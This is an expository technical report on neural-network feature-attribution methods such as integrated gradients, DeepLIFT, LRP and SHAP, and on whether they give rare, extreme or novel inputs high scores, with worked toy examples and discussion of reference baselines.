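# The reliability of feature-attribution methods for neural network classifiers, and whether they overweight rare or atypical inputs

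## What attribution scores are and what makes an input unusual

A feature-attribution method takes a trained classifier and one input, and gives each part of the input a number, called an attribution score, for its share in the classifier's output. The parts are pixels in a photograph, words in a film review, and entries such as age or blood pressure in a patient's record. A heatmap is an image that shows the scores of all pixels as colours.

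Researchers developed these methods because a neural network contains no rule that a person can read. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) argues that a doctor can judge a diagnosis better after seeing which part of a scan led to it. Developers also use heatmaps to catch models that rely on the wrong thing. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. However, the methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six of them on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports. Interpreting two heatmaps of one prediction therefore requires knowing what each method computes.

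### Classifiers, logits and gradients

A classifier is a function that turns a list of numbers, the input, into one number for each class. A neural network does this in layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit the labels of the training examples.

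The last layer gives each class a number, called a logit, which can take any value. A final step converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods mostly work on the logit of a single class. In this report, f(x) is that logit for the input x = (x₁, …, xₙ).

The gradient of f at x is a list of n slopes. Its entry for feature i, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the logit changes when xᵢ changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay fixed. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one pass from the output back to the input. The slope at a ReLU is 1 if the total was positive and 0 if it was negative. A ReLU network is therefore linear on each of many regions of the input space, and the gradient gives the slopes for the region containing x but no information about neighbouring regions.

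An attribution score is meant to measure how much of f(x) comes from feature i. Even for a linear model, this can reasonably mean either how sensitive the output is to the feature or how much the feature contributes to it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a forecast of someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. If x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, C is $115,000. The slopes measure sensitivity, which is higher for x₂ because an extra dollar there adds $10 to C, compared with $1.05 for x₁. But x₁ contributes more, accounting for $105,000 of C compared with $10,000 for x₂.

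### The main methods

The plain gradient, the earliest of the gradient-based methods, uses the slope itself:

score of xᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

A pixel scores high if a small change to its value would change the logit by a relatively large amount. Many implementations ignore whether the logit would rise or fall. For colour images, Wang and colleagues describe a version that scores each pixel by the largest absolute slope among its red, green and blue values.

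Gradient times input turns the sensitivity into a contribution:

score of xᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient-times-input multiplies the slope for a feature by the feature's value. This assumes that the slope is the same all the way from zero to the input x, which is true for a linear model.

Integrated gradients drops the assumption. Sundararajan and colleagues begin at a reference input x′ that stands for the absence of the features (a black image, for instance), move in a straight line to x, and average the slope along the way:

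score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores then add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, and they can change with the choice of x′. The argument for averaging uses a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the gradient method gives the only feature a score of 0, while integrated gradients with x′ = 0 gives it a score of 1.

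Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, reach much the same goal with a single backward pass. Their method, DeepLIFT, runs the network on both x and x′ and records the totals z and z′ that enter each ReLU. In its basic form, the Rescale rule, it then backpropagates with a ratio of differences in place of the ReLU's slope,

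m = (ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′)) / (z − z′)

and multiplies the outcome by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The ratio m is the average slope of the ReLU between the reference input and the actual one, so a unit that has gone flat at x can still pass credit back. These scores, too, add up to f(x) − f(x′). Ancona and colleagues found DeepLIFT a close and faster stand-in for integrated gradients on most of their networks. The two parted company in a text model whose units multiply one another's outputs.

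Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts with the logit as a stock of "relevance" and divides it among the units below, layer by layer. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, state the conservation principle behind it: a unit must pass on exactly as much relevance as it receives, so that the scores of the inputs add up to the output. The basic rule splits the relevance Rⱼ of unit j in proportion to what each input i delivered:

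Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ and zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j and bⱼ the bias. The score of a feature is the sum of all the shares that reach it. When large positive and negative deliveries nearly cancel, zⱼ comes close to 0 and the shares can grow without limit. The epsilon rule guards against this with a small constant in the denominator, which takes the sign of zⱼ:

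Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ ± ε) · Rⱼ

The alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative deliveries separately, so that a user can set how much the evidence against a class counts:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α + β = 1

Conservation is only approximate in practice, because biases absorb or inject some relevance and ε absorbs a little more. Anders and colleagues, who maintain LRP software, say that the simplest variants are not universally recommended and that it is good practice to use different rules for different layers. A finding about the epsilon rule therefore may not apply to LRP as specialists use it.

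Deconvolution and guided backpropagation change only how the backward pass handles a ReLU. Let z be the ReLU's input on the forward pass, and s the signal that reaches it from the layer above on the backward pass.

| Method | Condition for passing s on |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | z > 0 |
| Deconvolution | s > 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and s > 0 |

Deconvolution traces everything that would raise the logit, whether or not the unit was active, while guided backpropagation does so only through active units. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that both methods can miss features that count against the class because they discard negative signals.

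SHAP comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat features as the players. Write v(S) for the output one would expect if one knew only the features in the set S. Then

score of xᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. In words: reveal the features one at a time in every possible order, and average the change that occurs when xᵢ joins. For a linear model with independent features the formula shrinks to wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the weight times the distance of the feature from its mean. An exact calculation needs a value for each of the 2ⁿ sets, so software approximates.

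GradientSHAP is one such approximation. It averages integrated gradients over many reference inputs x′, which it draws from a reference distribution such as the training data, with α drawn evenly between 0 and 1:

score of xᵢ = E [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) ]

Grad-CAM works on image networks and stops short of the pixels. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a set of coarse maps Aₖ, each of which shows where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient and keeps the positive part of the sum:

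map = ReLU(Σₖ ωₖAₖ), with ωₖ = the average of ∂f/∂Aₖ over all positions

The map highlights a region if it contains patterns that raise the logit. The values do not add up to the logit, and enlarging the map necessarily blurs it.

### A network with two inputs

A network small enough for pencil and paper shows how far these formulas can part. It has two ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 5), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), f = h₁ + 2h₂

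Suppose that in the training data x₁ is usually about 1 and x₂ about 2. At the ordinary input (1, 2), the total entering h₁ is −2, so h₁ is off and f = 4. At the input (8, 2), where x₁ is extreme, h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 2, so f = 9.

Both units are on, so the gradient is 1 for x₁ (through h₁) and 1 + 2 = 3 for x₂ (through both). Gradient times input gives scores of 8 · 1 = 8 and 2 · 3 = 6. For integrated gradients with (0, 0) as the reference input, the straight path runs through the points (8α, 2α), and h₁ switches on halfway, when 10α exceeds 5. The average gradient along the path is therefore ½ for x₁ and ½ + 2 = 2½ for x₂, which gives scores of 8 · ½ = 4 and 2 · 2½ = 5.

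| Calculation at the input (8, 2) | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Drop in f when that input alone becomes 0 | 5 | 6 | 11 |

For the same prediction, x₁ comes out as a third as important as x₂, a third more important, or slightly less important, depending on the attribution method. Only the integrated gradients scores add up to the logit. The gradient times input scores overshoot it by 5, which is the size of h₁'s bias. The unit h₁ stays inactive until its total input exceeds 5, but gradient times input credits x₁ and x₂ as though h₁ had responded from zero.

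The epsilon rule of LRP, with a negligible ε, also gives 8 and 6. Unit h₁ has a relevance of 5 and a net total of 5. x₁ contributed 8 to that total, so it receives 8/5 · 5 = 8. Ancona and colleagues proved that this match holds for all ReLU networks, including those with biases. Sarpong and Commey limit the equivalence to networks without biases, but that limit applies only to a version of the rule that leaves the bias out of the denominator, which would change the scores here to 4 and 5.

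DeepLIFT and the Shapley value, both measured from (0, 0), also give 4 and 5, but the methods can differ on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues note that for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ while the Shapley value splits it evenly, and they concede that preferring either is somewhat subjective. At the ordinary input (1, 2), deconvolution gives x₁ a score of 1 even though h₁, the only unit that x₁ feeds, is off and the true slope is 0.

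The last row of the table is the closest to an independent check, and no method reproduces it. No method could reproduce every such check, because one number per feature can't represent interactions between features. Ancona and colleagues proved that the scores from the methods they compared match the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly.

### What readers take a score to mean

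A doctor who sees a bright patch on a heatmap of a chest X-ray may conclude that the patch mattered to this output. That is a claim about the function f, namely that altering the patch changes the logit. A score is faithful if it matches what the model computes, whether or not the model is right about the patient. Faithfulness can in principle be checked because f can be computed, but the table above shows that "what the model computes" still needs a precise definition.

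She may also conclude that the patch carries information about the disease, meaning that the feature and the label are associated across patients, regardless of what any model does. A model can ignore an informative feature or use an uninformative one, such as a suppressor, which helps only by cancelling noise in another feature. An attribution that is faithful to the model can therefore differ from one that identifies informative features, and a method may be designed to produce either.

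The two aims lead to different choices of v in SHAP. Suppose the model is f = x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in all the data, with both averaging 0. At the input (1, 1), the interventional version computes v for x₂ alone by setting x₂ to 1 and filling in x₁ independently from the data. The expected output is 0, and the Shapley values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which is faithful to a model that never uses x₂. The conditional version infers from x₂ = 1 that x₁ = 1, so the expected output is 1 and each feature receives ½, since both are equally informative. The two versions agree only when features are independent. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers still disagree about which to use. Janzing and colleagues reject the conditional version for most uses because it confuses association with causation, while Aas and colleagues object that the interventional version evaluates the model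 on combinations of feature values that never occur. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by conditional expectation but offer independence as a simplifying assumption for computing it, so users may see interventional scores even though the definition is conditional.

Finally, the doctor cannot conclude from one heatmap that the model learned in training to look for such patches, because the heatmap covers only one prediction. Anders and colleagues stress that separate explanations do not reveal a model's systematic behaviour, and their software clusters heatmaps across a whole dataset for this reason. A score of zero does not show that the model learned nothing about an input. In the two-input network, the gradient for x₁ at (1, 2) is 0, although training has given x₁ a weight that affects the output at larger values. Nor does a high score show that the model learned to look for a feature. Suppose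 someone puts a sticker on the X-ray plate, of a kind that no training image contained. Units that respond to edges will respond to the sticker's edges, and the logit may change. If it does, a high score for the sticker would be faithful, but it would tell the doctor nothing about the disease, and the model would have learned nothing about stickers in training.

### Four senses of "unusual"

The sticker is unusual in a different way from the value x₁ = 8. People who complain that attribution methods overweight unusual inputs tend to treat four different properties as one, so each property needs its own name.

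| Sense | Meaning | In an image | In a table or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme value | Far from the feature's average in the training data | A glaring pixel in a spot that is dark in nearly every training image | A blood pressure of 240 among patients who average 125 |
| Rare feature | Occurs in few training examples | A hospital's metal marker, visible in 1 X-ray in 1,000 | A technical word that a handful of reviews contain |
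| Novel feature | Occurs in no training example, only at test time | A watermark of a design introduced after training | A product code that did not exist when the data were collected |
| Salient feature | Stands out by brightness, contrast or edges, whatever the model has learned | A white fence behind a dark dog | The nearest counterpart is a word in capitals, which catches a reader's eye |

These properties overlap, but an input can have one without the others. White strokes on black are salient in images of handwritten digits, but they appear in every image, so they are neither rare nor novel. A rare word may be encoded as an ordinary 1 in a column of zeros, so a rare input need not have a large value. An extreme value can also be a small number, such as a black pixel where the training images are nearly always bright. If black is encoded as 0, gradient times input gives that pixel a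 score of exactly 0.

The formulas relate more directly to some of the four senses of "unusual" than to others. Gradient times input contains the factor xᵢ, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT contain xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and linear SHAP contains xᵢ − E[xᵢ]. If the slope is held fixed, a value further from the comparison point gets a larger score, so these methods have a built-in tendency to give extreme values high scores. The same factor can also carry an image's own contrast into its heatmap and so favour salient features. Ancona and colleagues note that multiplying by the input often makes heatmaps look sharper, and that it is still unclear how much of that sharpness comes from the original image.

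The formulas for the plain gradient, gradient times input and LRP do not include the number of training examples that contain a feature. That number can affect these scores only through the trained weights, and for a novel feature, training had no examples from which to set a response. Whether the weights produce large or small slopes depends on the trained network and cannot be determined from the definitions. In SHAP and GradientSHAP, frequency also affects the scores through the reference distribution.

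### Misreport or correct report

Suppose that x₁ = 8 in the two-input network comes from a broken sensor. Gradient times input gives x₁ 8 points out of 14, which is too high, since resetting x₁ to its usual value of 1 lowers the logit by only 5. But 5 is still more than half of the output of 9, so the network does react to the broken sensor, and a score near 0 would hide a real weakness. The inflated part of the score is an error of the method, but the rest correctly describes the network's response to an input it perhaps should ignore.

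A high score on an unusual feature may misrepresent the model, or it may accurately reflect a model that reacts to unusual features. "Too much weight" can mean that the score exceeds the feature's effect on the logit, which makes the method unfaithful. It can also mean that the score exceeds the feature's value as evidence for the label, in which case the fault may lie with the model alone. A rare feature can have a high score on an input that contains it and still hardly affect accuracy over the whole dataset, because few inputs contain it.

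An attribution for a model with two inputs can be checked by hand, but checking one for an image with a hundred thousand pixels requires altering the image and measuring how the output changes. The altered image may itself be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they could not think of an empirical test that separated artefacts of the altered data from a misbehaving model or a misbehaving attribution method. Judging heatmaps by eye is even worse. Ancona and colleagues observe that people favour explanations that match their expectations and mark down methods that may reflect the network more closely. For example, a viewer who is sure that a watermark is irrelevant will blame the method for highlighting it, even when the classifier depends on the watermark.

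## How a score depends on the input chosen as normal

Integrated gradients produces one heatmap of a chest X-ray when the reference input is a black image and a different one when it is an average X-ray, even though the classifier and its output are the same both times.

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, put three of the main methods into a form that makes this dependence easy to see. In integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and basic LRP,

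score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · Kᵢ

where Kᵢ is a sensitivity term, a measure of how strongly the logit responds to feature i. The formulas for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT already contain the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Basic LRP fits the same form with x′ = 0 and the ratio ReLU(z)/z in place of each ReLU's slope. Anyone who uses basic LRP is therefore comparing the input with zero, even though the method never asks for a reference input.

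### A zero for whatever matches the reference

The theorem of Hsieh and colleagues follows because the first factor is 0 when xᵢ = x′ᵢ. The score is then 0, however large Kᵢ is and however much the prediction depends on that feature. They call a method with this property "biased to the reference value" and prove that the Shapley value also has it when it uses a single reference input. Their example is a photograph of a black dog. With a black reference image, every black pixel scores 0, even if the classifier relies on the dog's dark outline.

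Suppose the reference for the two-input network f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 5) + 2·ReLU(x₂) is the ordinary training input (1, 2) instead of (0, 0). At (8, 2), integrated gradients then gives x₁, the broken sensor, a score of 5. This is exactly how much the logit falls when the sensor returns to its usual value of 1, so it measures the sensor's effect better than any score measured from zero. But x₂ gets a score of 0, although the term 2·ReLU(x₂) supplies 4 of the 9 points of output.

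It is debatable whether the zero score is a defect. Sarpong and Commey list the same property, called "missingness", among the axioms from which Lundberg and Lee derived the Shapley value for feature attribution. On that view, a feature that does not differ from the reference cannot explain a difference in output, and the mistake in the black dog example is using black to represent absence when some dogs are black.

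The result is weaker for unusual features, which are far from the reference. When a reference distribution replaces the single reference input, most methods no longer automatically give any value a score of zero. Hsieh and colleagues remark that values close to the distribution will still score lower than values far from it, but they give no proof and leave the size of the effect to future work.

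In a linear model, a feature's score grows in proportion to its distance from the reference because the sensitivity term Kᵢ is constant. In other models, a change in Kᵢ can cancel the effect of distance. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat beyond x = 1, so integrated gradients from 0 gives x = 200 the same score of 1 as x = 2, because the average gradient falls to 1/200. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so if only one feature differs from the reference, its score must equal the change in the logit. Gradient times input and basic LRP don't guarantee completeness in networks with biases, which is why x₁ gets an inflated 8 points at (8, 2).

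### A rare yes/no feature

When the training data serve as the reference, a feature's score depends on how often the feature occurs. Suppose a linear model has a feature that is 1 if a hospital's metal marker is visible on an X-ray and 0 otherwise. The feature has a weight of 1, is independent of the other features and equals 1 in a share p of the training cases. Its Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its training mean, p. The score is therefore 1 − p when the marker is present and −p when it is absent.

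| Share p of cases with the marker | Score when present | Score when absent | Average absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.0198 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.0198 |

A marker's score on a single X-ray depends heavily on how rare the marker is. A visible marker scores 0.99 if 1 in 100 X-rays has it and 0.01 if 99 in 100 do, even though the model responds to it identically in both cases. The absence of a marker also gets a large score when absence is rare. If 99 in 100 X-rays have the marker, an X-ray without it scores −0.99.

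If the same model has a rare feature (p = 0.01) and a common one (p = 0.99), both with a weight of 1, then for an input that has both, the rare feature scores 0.99 and the common one 0.01. Yet removing either feature lowers the logit by 1, so anyone who reads the scores as the effects of removal will wrongly conclude that the rare feature is 99 times as important. The scores correctly show how much each feature raised this output above the average output, and the rare feature accounts for nearly all of that increase.

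The rare marker's advantage disappears when absolute scores are averaged over the whole dataset. The average is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p), which is the same at p = 0.01 and p = 0.99 and about 25 times larger at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01, half of the marker's total absolute score comes from the 1% of X-rays that show it, and the other half is spread over the rest as small negative scores. The rare marker will therefore rank near the bottom when features are ordered by average absolute score, but near the top in the few heatmaps where it appears.

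With a reference of zero, a feature scores 1 when present and 0 when absent, however rare it is. Its average absolute score is therefore p, the share of cases that have it. The common feature looks 99 times as important as the rare one over the dataset, but equally important in a case that has both.

This independence from rarity depends on how the developers encode the data. Many subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation before training. Zero then stands for the average value, and for a model that computes the same function of the original data, gradient times input again returns 1 − p and −p. The constant-shift test, described in a later section, checks attribution methods using re-encodings of this kind.

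### Ways of defining normal

For the marker with a weight of 1, the candidate references give these scores:

| Reference | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, meaning no marker | 1 | 0 |
| Training mean, or random training examples | 1 − p | −p |
| Present and absent equally likely | ½ | −½ |
| Only training examples that show the marker | 0 | −1 |

An all-zero reference input suits data in which zero means that a feature is absent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input for which the model's output is close to zero, such as a black image for photographs or an all-zero word vector for text, so that the scores add up to approximately the output itself.

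Using the training mean as the reference avoids treating black as a special value, but Hsieh and colleagues show that it can create a new blind spot. If one averages LRP scores over many reference inputs, a feature scores exactly 0 when its value equals the mean of those inputs. The mean may also be an impossible input, such as a value of 0.01 for a marker that can only be present or absent, or the grey blur produced by averaging a thousand photographs.

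Using random training examples as baselines avoids the blur. Expected gradients does this, with the same formula as GradientSHAP. Its scores add up to the difference between the input's logit and the average logit over the training examples. For a neural network, these scores can differ from those computed with the training mean as the baseline. They are the same for a linear model because its average output equals its output for the average input.

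Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, tested several of these choices on a toy hiring system for a moving company. Each applicant has two yes/no features, being male and lifting well. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women, none of whom lift well. One model hires every man, and another hires only men who lift well. The table gives the exact Shapley values for a man who lifts well, whom both models hire.

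| Source of values for the features left out | Hires all men: male, lifting | Hires men who lift well: male, lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who match on the known feature (conditional) | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |
| All applicants (marginal) | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.45 |
| All applicants, each feature drawn separately | 0.10, 0 | 0.075, 0.475 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 0.50, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |

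The model that hires only men who lift well requires both features, so it treats them alike. But when the applicants serve as the reference distribution, lifting scores 0.45 and being male scores 0.05, because half of the applicants cannot lift well and only a tenth are not male. Merrick and Taly conclude that references drawn from the data give too little credit to features with common values. The marker example showed the same effect without an interaction. The two features score equally if the reference distribution makes all combinations of their values equally likely. They warn, however, that in realistic problems this option can draw so many irrelevant outliers that it masks the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs.

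Even the 0.05 score for being male, the common feature, depends entirely on how the model responds to an off-distribution input. To find what being male adds for a good lifter, the marginal calculation has to evaluate the model on women who lift well, and the data contain none. If training had produced a model that hires such women, its output would be the same for every real applicant, but the scores would be 0 for being male and 0.5 for lifting.

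The conditional version avoids such inputs, but it credits features that the model ignores, as it did with the copied feature. In the model that hires every man, lifting ability gets as much credit as being male, because all good lifters in the data are men. Merrick and Taly point out that the scores then hide the discrimination they were meant to reveal.

Conditional Shapley values can give a lot of credit to a rare feature that the model never uses. Suppose the model is f = x₁, with x₁ = 1 in half of all cases, and an unused marker occurs in 1 case in 100, always together with x₁ = 1. On an input with the marker, knowing that the marker is present raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, so the marker and x₁ each get a conditional Shapley value of 0.25. On all other inputs, the marker gets about −0.0025. The marker's marginal Shapley value is 0 on every input. Conditional expectations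 are also hard to estimate, as Sarpong and Commey note, and a rare value leaves few examples to estimate them from.

By Merrick and Taly's main theorem, a marginal Shapley value, which is computed against a reference distribution, is the average of the Shapley values against the individual reference inputs. The conditional version has no such decomposition. The marker's marginal score of 0.99 is therefore an average, and no comparison with a single real X-ray produces it. The score is 1 against each of the 99 X-rays in 100 that lack a marker and 0 against the one that has it.

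The decomposition also lets users choose a comparison group to suit their question. A doctor who compares an X-ray with those from all hospitals will find a high score for the marker. If she compares it only with X-rays from the one hospital that always uses the marker, the marker's score is 0, and the other scores show what else sets the patient apart. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) shows that narrowing the group has a limit, because all the scores shrink to zero as the reference inputs approach the input itself.

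### Between the reference and the input

Even with a sensible reference input, integrated gradients can rely on images unlike those the network was trained on. The method averages gradients along a straight line from the reference to the input. If the reference is a black image, the line passes through darkened copies of the input photograph. If the reference is another training photograph, the line passes through blends of the two, and a marker that is always either present or absent in training images can be half present at the midpoint. Few if any training images look like these, so training does little to constrain the gradients being averaged. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, speculated that Shapley values could produce artefacts because they require mixtures of the input and the reference that may be very unlike the training data. The same objection applies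 to the straight line used in integrated gradients.

The scores depend on the path even when both ends are fixed. In the two-input network, a path from (0, 0) to (8, 2) that raises x₁ first gives scores of 3 and 6. A path that raises x₂ first gives 5 and 4, and the straight line gives 4 and 5. Each pair adds up to 9.

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, trace some misleading scores to the straight line that integrated gradients follows from the baseline to the input. They trained a small network to separate points in two interlocking crescents. Its output was almost flat except at the boundary between the crescents, so points deep inside one crescent had nearly the same output and should have had similar scores. Integrated gradients gave some of them much larger scores than others, and a large positive score for one coordinate offset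 a large negative score for the other. For these points, most of the line ran through the steep region at the boundary.

Their alternative, Geodesic Integrated Gradients, measures the length of a path γ by how much the output changes along it,

L = ∫₀¹ |∇f(γ(t)) · γ′(t)| dt

and takes the shortest. For the crescents they linked each of 10,000 points to its 15 nearest neighbours and searched the network of links for the cheapest route. Images have too many dimensions for that, so there an optimiser bends the straight line away from steep regions, a procedure that Salek and Enguehard themselves call heuristic.

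Avoiding regions where the gradient is large doesn't guarantee that the path avoids unusual inputs, because a network can be flat on inputs that resemble nothing in its training data. Salek and Enguehard caution that if the penalty for steepness is too strong, the path may stray far from meaningful regions. They mention work by Lei and colleagues that addresses the problem more directly by using an image generator to keep the intermediate images close to the training distribution.

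It is also unclear whether the geodesic path avoids giving a score of zero to features that match the reference. Salek and Enguehard show a photograph of black jets in which integrated gradients, with a black reference, marks the jets as unimportant, while their method highlights them. A curved path can do this in principle, because a pixel may brighten and then darken again along the way, picking up a score in between. But the formula they print for the version with linked points still multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which would make the score exactly zero wherever the two values match.

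They also claim that the absolute scores add up to the absolute change in the logit if and only if the path is the shortest. This is false for the linear model f = x₁ + x₂. For a move from (0, 0) to (2, −1), every path gives scores of 2 and −1, so the absolute scores add up to 3, but the logit changes by only 1. The property is also of doubtful value, because a feature that counts against a class should have a negative score. Better evidence for the method is that it outperformed integrated gradients on photographs in tests that mask the highest-scoring pixels, though masking itself creates unusual inputs, as a later section explains.

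### Why people cite what is abnormal

One can defend a rare marker's high score as the correct answer to the question "what differs from normal here?". *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports, as a major finding of the social sciences, that everyday explanations also make comparisons, saying why one thing happened rather than another. The philosopher Germund Hesslow included comparison objects in his definition of explanation. For example, a good explanation of why a spider has eight legs, unlike a set of beetles, picks out what the spider has and the beetles lack. In feature attribution, the reference distribution supplies the comparison objects.

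Merrick and Taly draw on norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. According to the theory, people judge how normal or surprising an event is by comparing it with alternatives that the event itself brings to mind, from memory or imagination, rather than with a fixed standard.

Experiments support the idea that people focus on what was unusual when they imagine how an event could have gone differently. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had participants read about a Mr Jones, who died when a truck hit his car. In one version he had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had left work early. Participants then completed a sentence beginning "if only", as a member of his family might. They changed the route more often when they had read about the unusual route, and the time more often when they had read about the early departure. This pattern is similar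 to an attribution method giving a rare feature a high score.

The same research shows that the analogy is limited, because "abnormal" in human judgement covers control, propriety and point of view as well as frequency, while the share p measures only frequency. Kahneman and Tversky noted that participants did not simply undo the least probable event. When asked to take the side of the truck driver's family, they more often changed what the driver had done. In a study by Girotto and colleagues, several delays made a man come home too late to help his wife, and participants mostly undid his decision to stop at a bar. They preferred to change what he could control, whether or not it was abnormal. McCloy and Byrne found that people favour socially inappropriate actions as causes. The participants also judged stories about people, not classifier outputs.

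This supports Merrick and Taly's advice to choose the comparison group deliberately. It gives much less support to using the training set as the default, because a doctor who asks "why this diagnosis?" may not have the average training X-ray in mind. If the heatmap is shown without its reference, she cannot tell what the X-ray is being compared with. Sarpong and Commey therefore urge researchers to report the assumptions behind every attribution.

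### Unusual inputs and unexpected outcomes

There is one sense of "what is abnormal here?" that these scores cannot address at all. Idé and Abe study models that predict a number, such as a building's energy use from temperature and humidity. Suppose the model predicts 100 units and the meter reads 300. An engineer wants to know which input is responsible for the gap. Idé and Abe prove that integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME give the same scores whether the meter reads 300 or 100, a property they call "deviation-agnostic". (LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, evaluates the model at random points near the input and fits a linear model to the results; the fitted slopes are the scores.)

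The proof shows that integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME give the same scores for the gap F = f(x) − y, where y is the observed outcome, as for f. Since y does not vary with xᵢ, F and f have the same gradient with respect to xᵢ, so integrated gradients is unchanged. A Shapley value is built from differences between two expected outputs, and y cancels in each difference. In LIME, subtracting y changes the intercept of the fitted line but not its slopes, which are the scores.

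Idé and Abe prove this for numerical predictions, but the same reasoning applies to classifiers because none of the formulas contains the true label. A rare marker on an X-ray gets the same score whether or not the model classifies the image correctly. The result rules out the reading that a high score on an unusual feature explains why the case turned out unexpectedly, but it does not refute the weaker contrastive defence, which concerns why this output differs from the average output. This matters in practice, since published work cited by Idé and Abe used Shapley values to explain sensor faults, unexpected crop yields and unusual warranty claims.

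They also show that the marginal Shapley value and expected gradients agree up to second order, so the two coincide for any model whose terms go no higher than squares and products of two features. Switching from one to the other will therefore often do little to reduce the influence of rarity. LIME, in its simplest form, estimates the local gradient and so lacks the distance factor. For the engineer's question, they instead propose searching near the input for the change that would make the observed outcome most probable under the model, and scoring each feature by the size of its change.

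Another way to study abnormality is to attribute an output that measures it. Shen and Melchior (2023), in *Multiscale Feature Attribution for Outliers*, did this for a model that assigns a probability to a galaxy's spectrum, the brightness of its light at each wavelength. They examined a spectrum to which the model had assigned a low probability. A calibration fault had distorted its whole blue end, making some brightness values negative, and some of its emission lines had two peaks, a sign of gas moving at different speeds. An all-zero spectrum was unsuitable as a reference, so they drew references at random from the data and adjusted them to the galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light.

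The gradient-based methods, including expected gradients, marked the double-peaked lines but gave no significant scores to the blue end, which was a broad and obvious abnormality. This was presumably because the model's output was insensitive to changes at any one wavelength there. Shen and Melchior's own method, which inserts segments of the odd spectrum into normal ones so that most of each test input stays normal, picked up both anomalies. These results come from a single spectrum, and Shen and Melchior judged them by eye in favour of their own method. The blue end is still a counterexample to any general rule that features far from the reference score high.

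## What mathematics says about gradients of trained networks

The sensitivity term in an attribution score depends on the trained weights. A linear classifier is simple enough that we can work out exactly what happens to the weight of a novel feature.

### Weights that training never changes

Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, with labels y of +1 (disease) and −1 (no disease). Under the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), each step of gradient descent changes the weight of feature i by the average over the training examples of

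η · y · s · xᵢ, with s = 1 / (1 + e^(y·f(x)))

Here η is the step size, and s is a number between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 if the classifier is confidently right about the example and close to 1 if it is badly wrong. Because the update has xᵢ as a factor, the weight keeps its random initial value if xᵢ is 0 in every training example.

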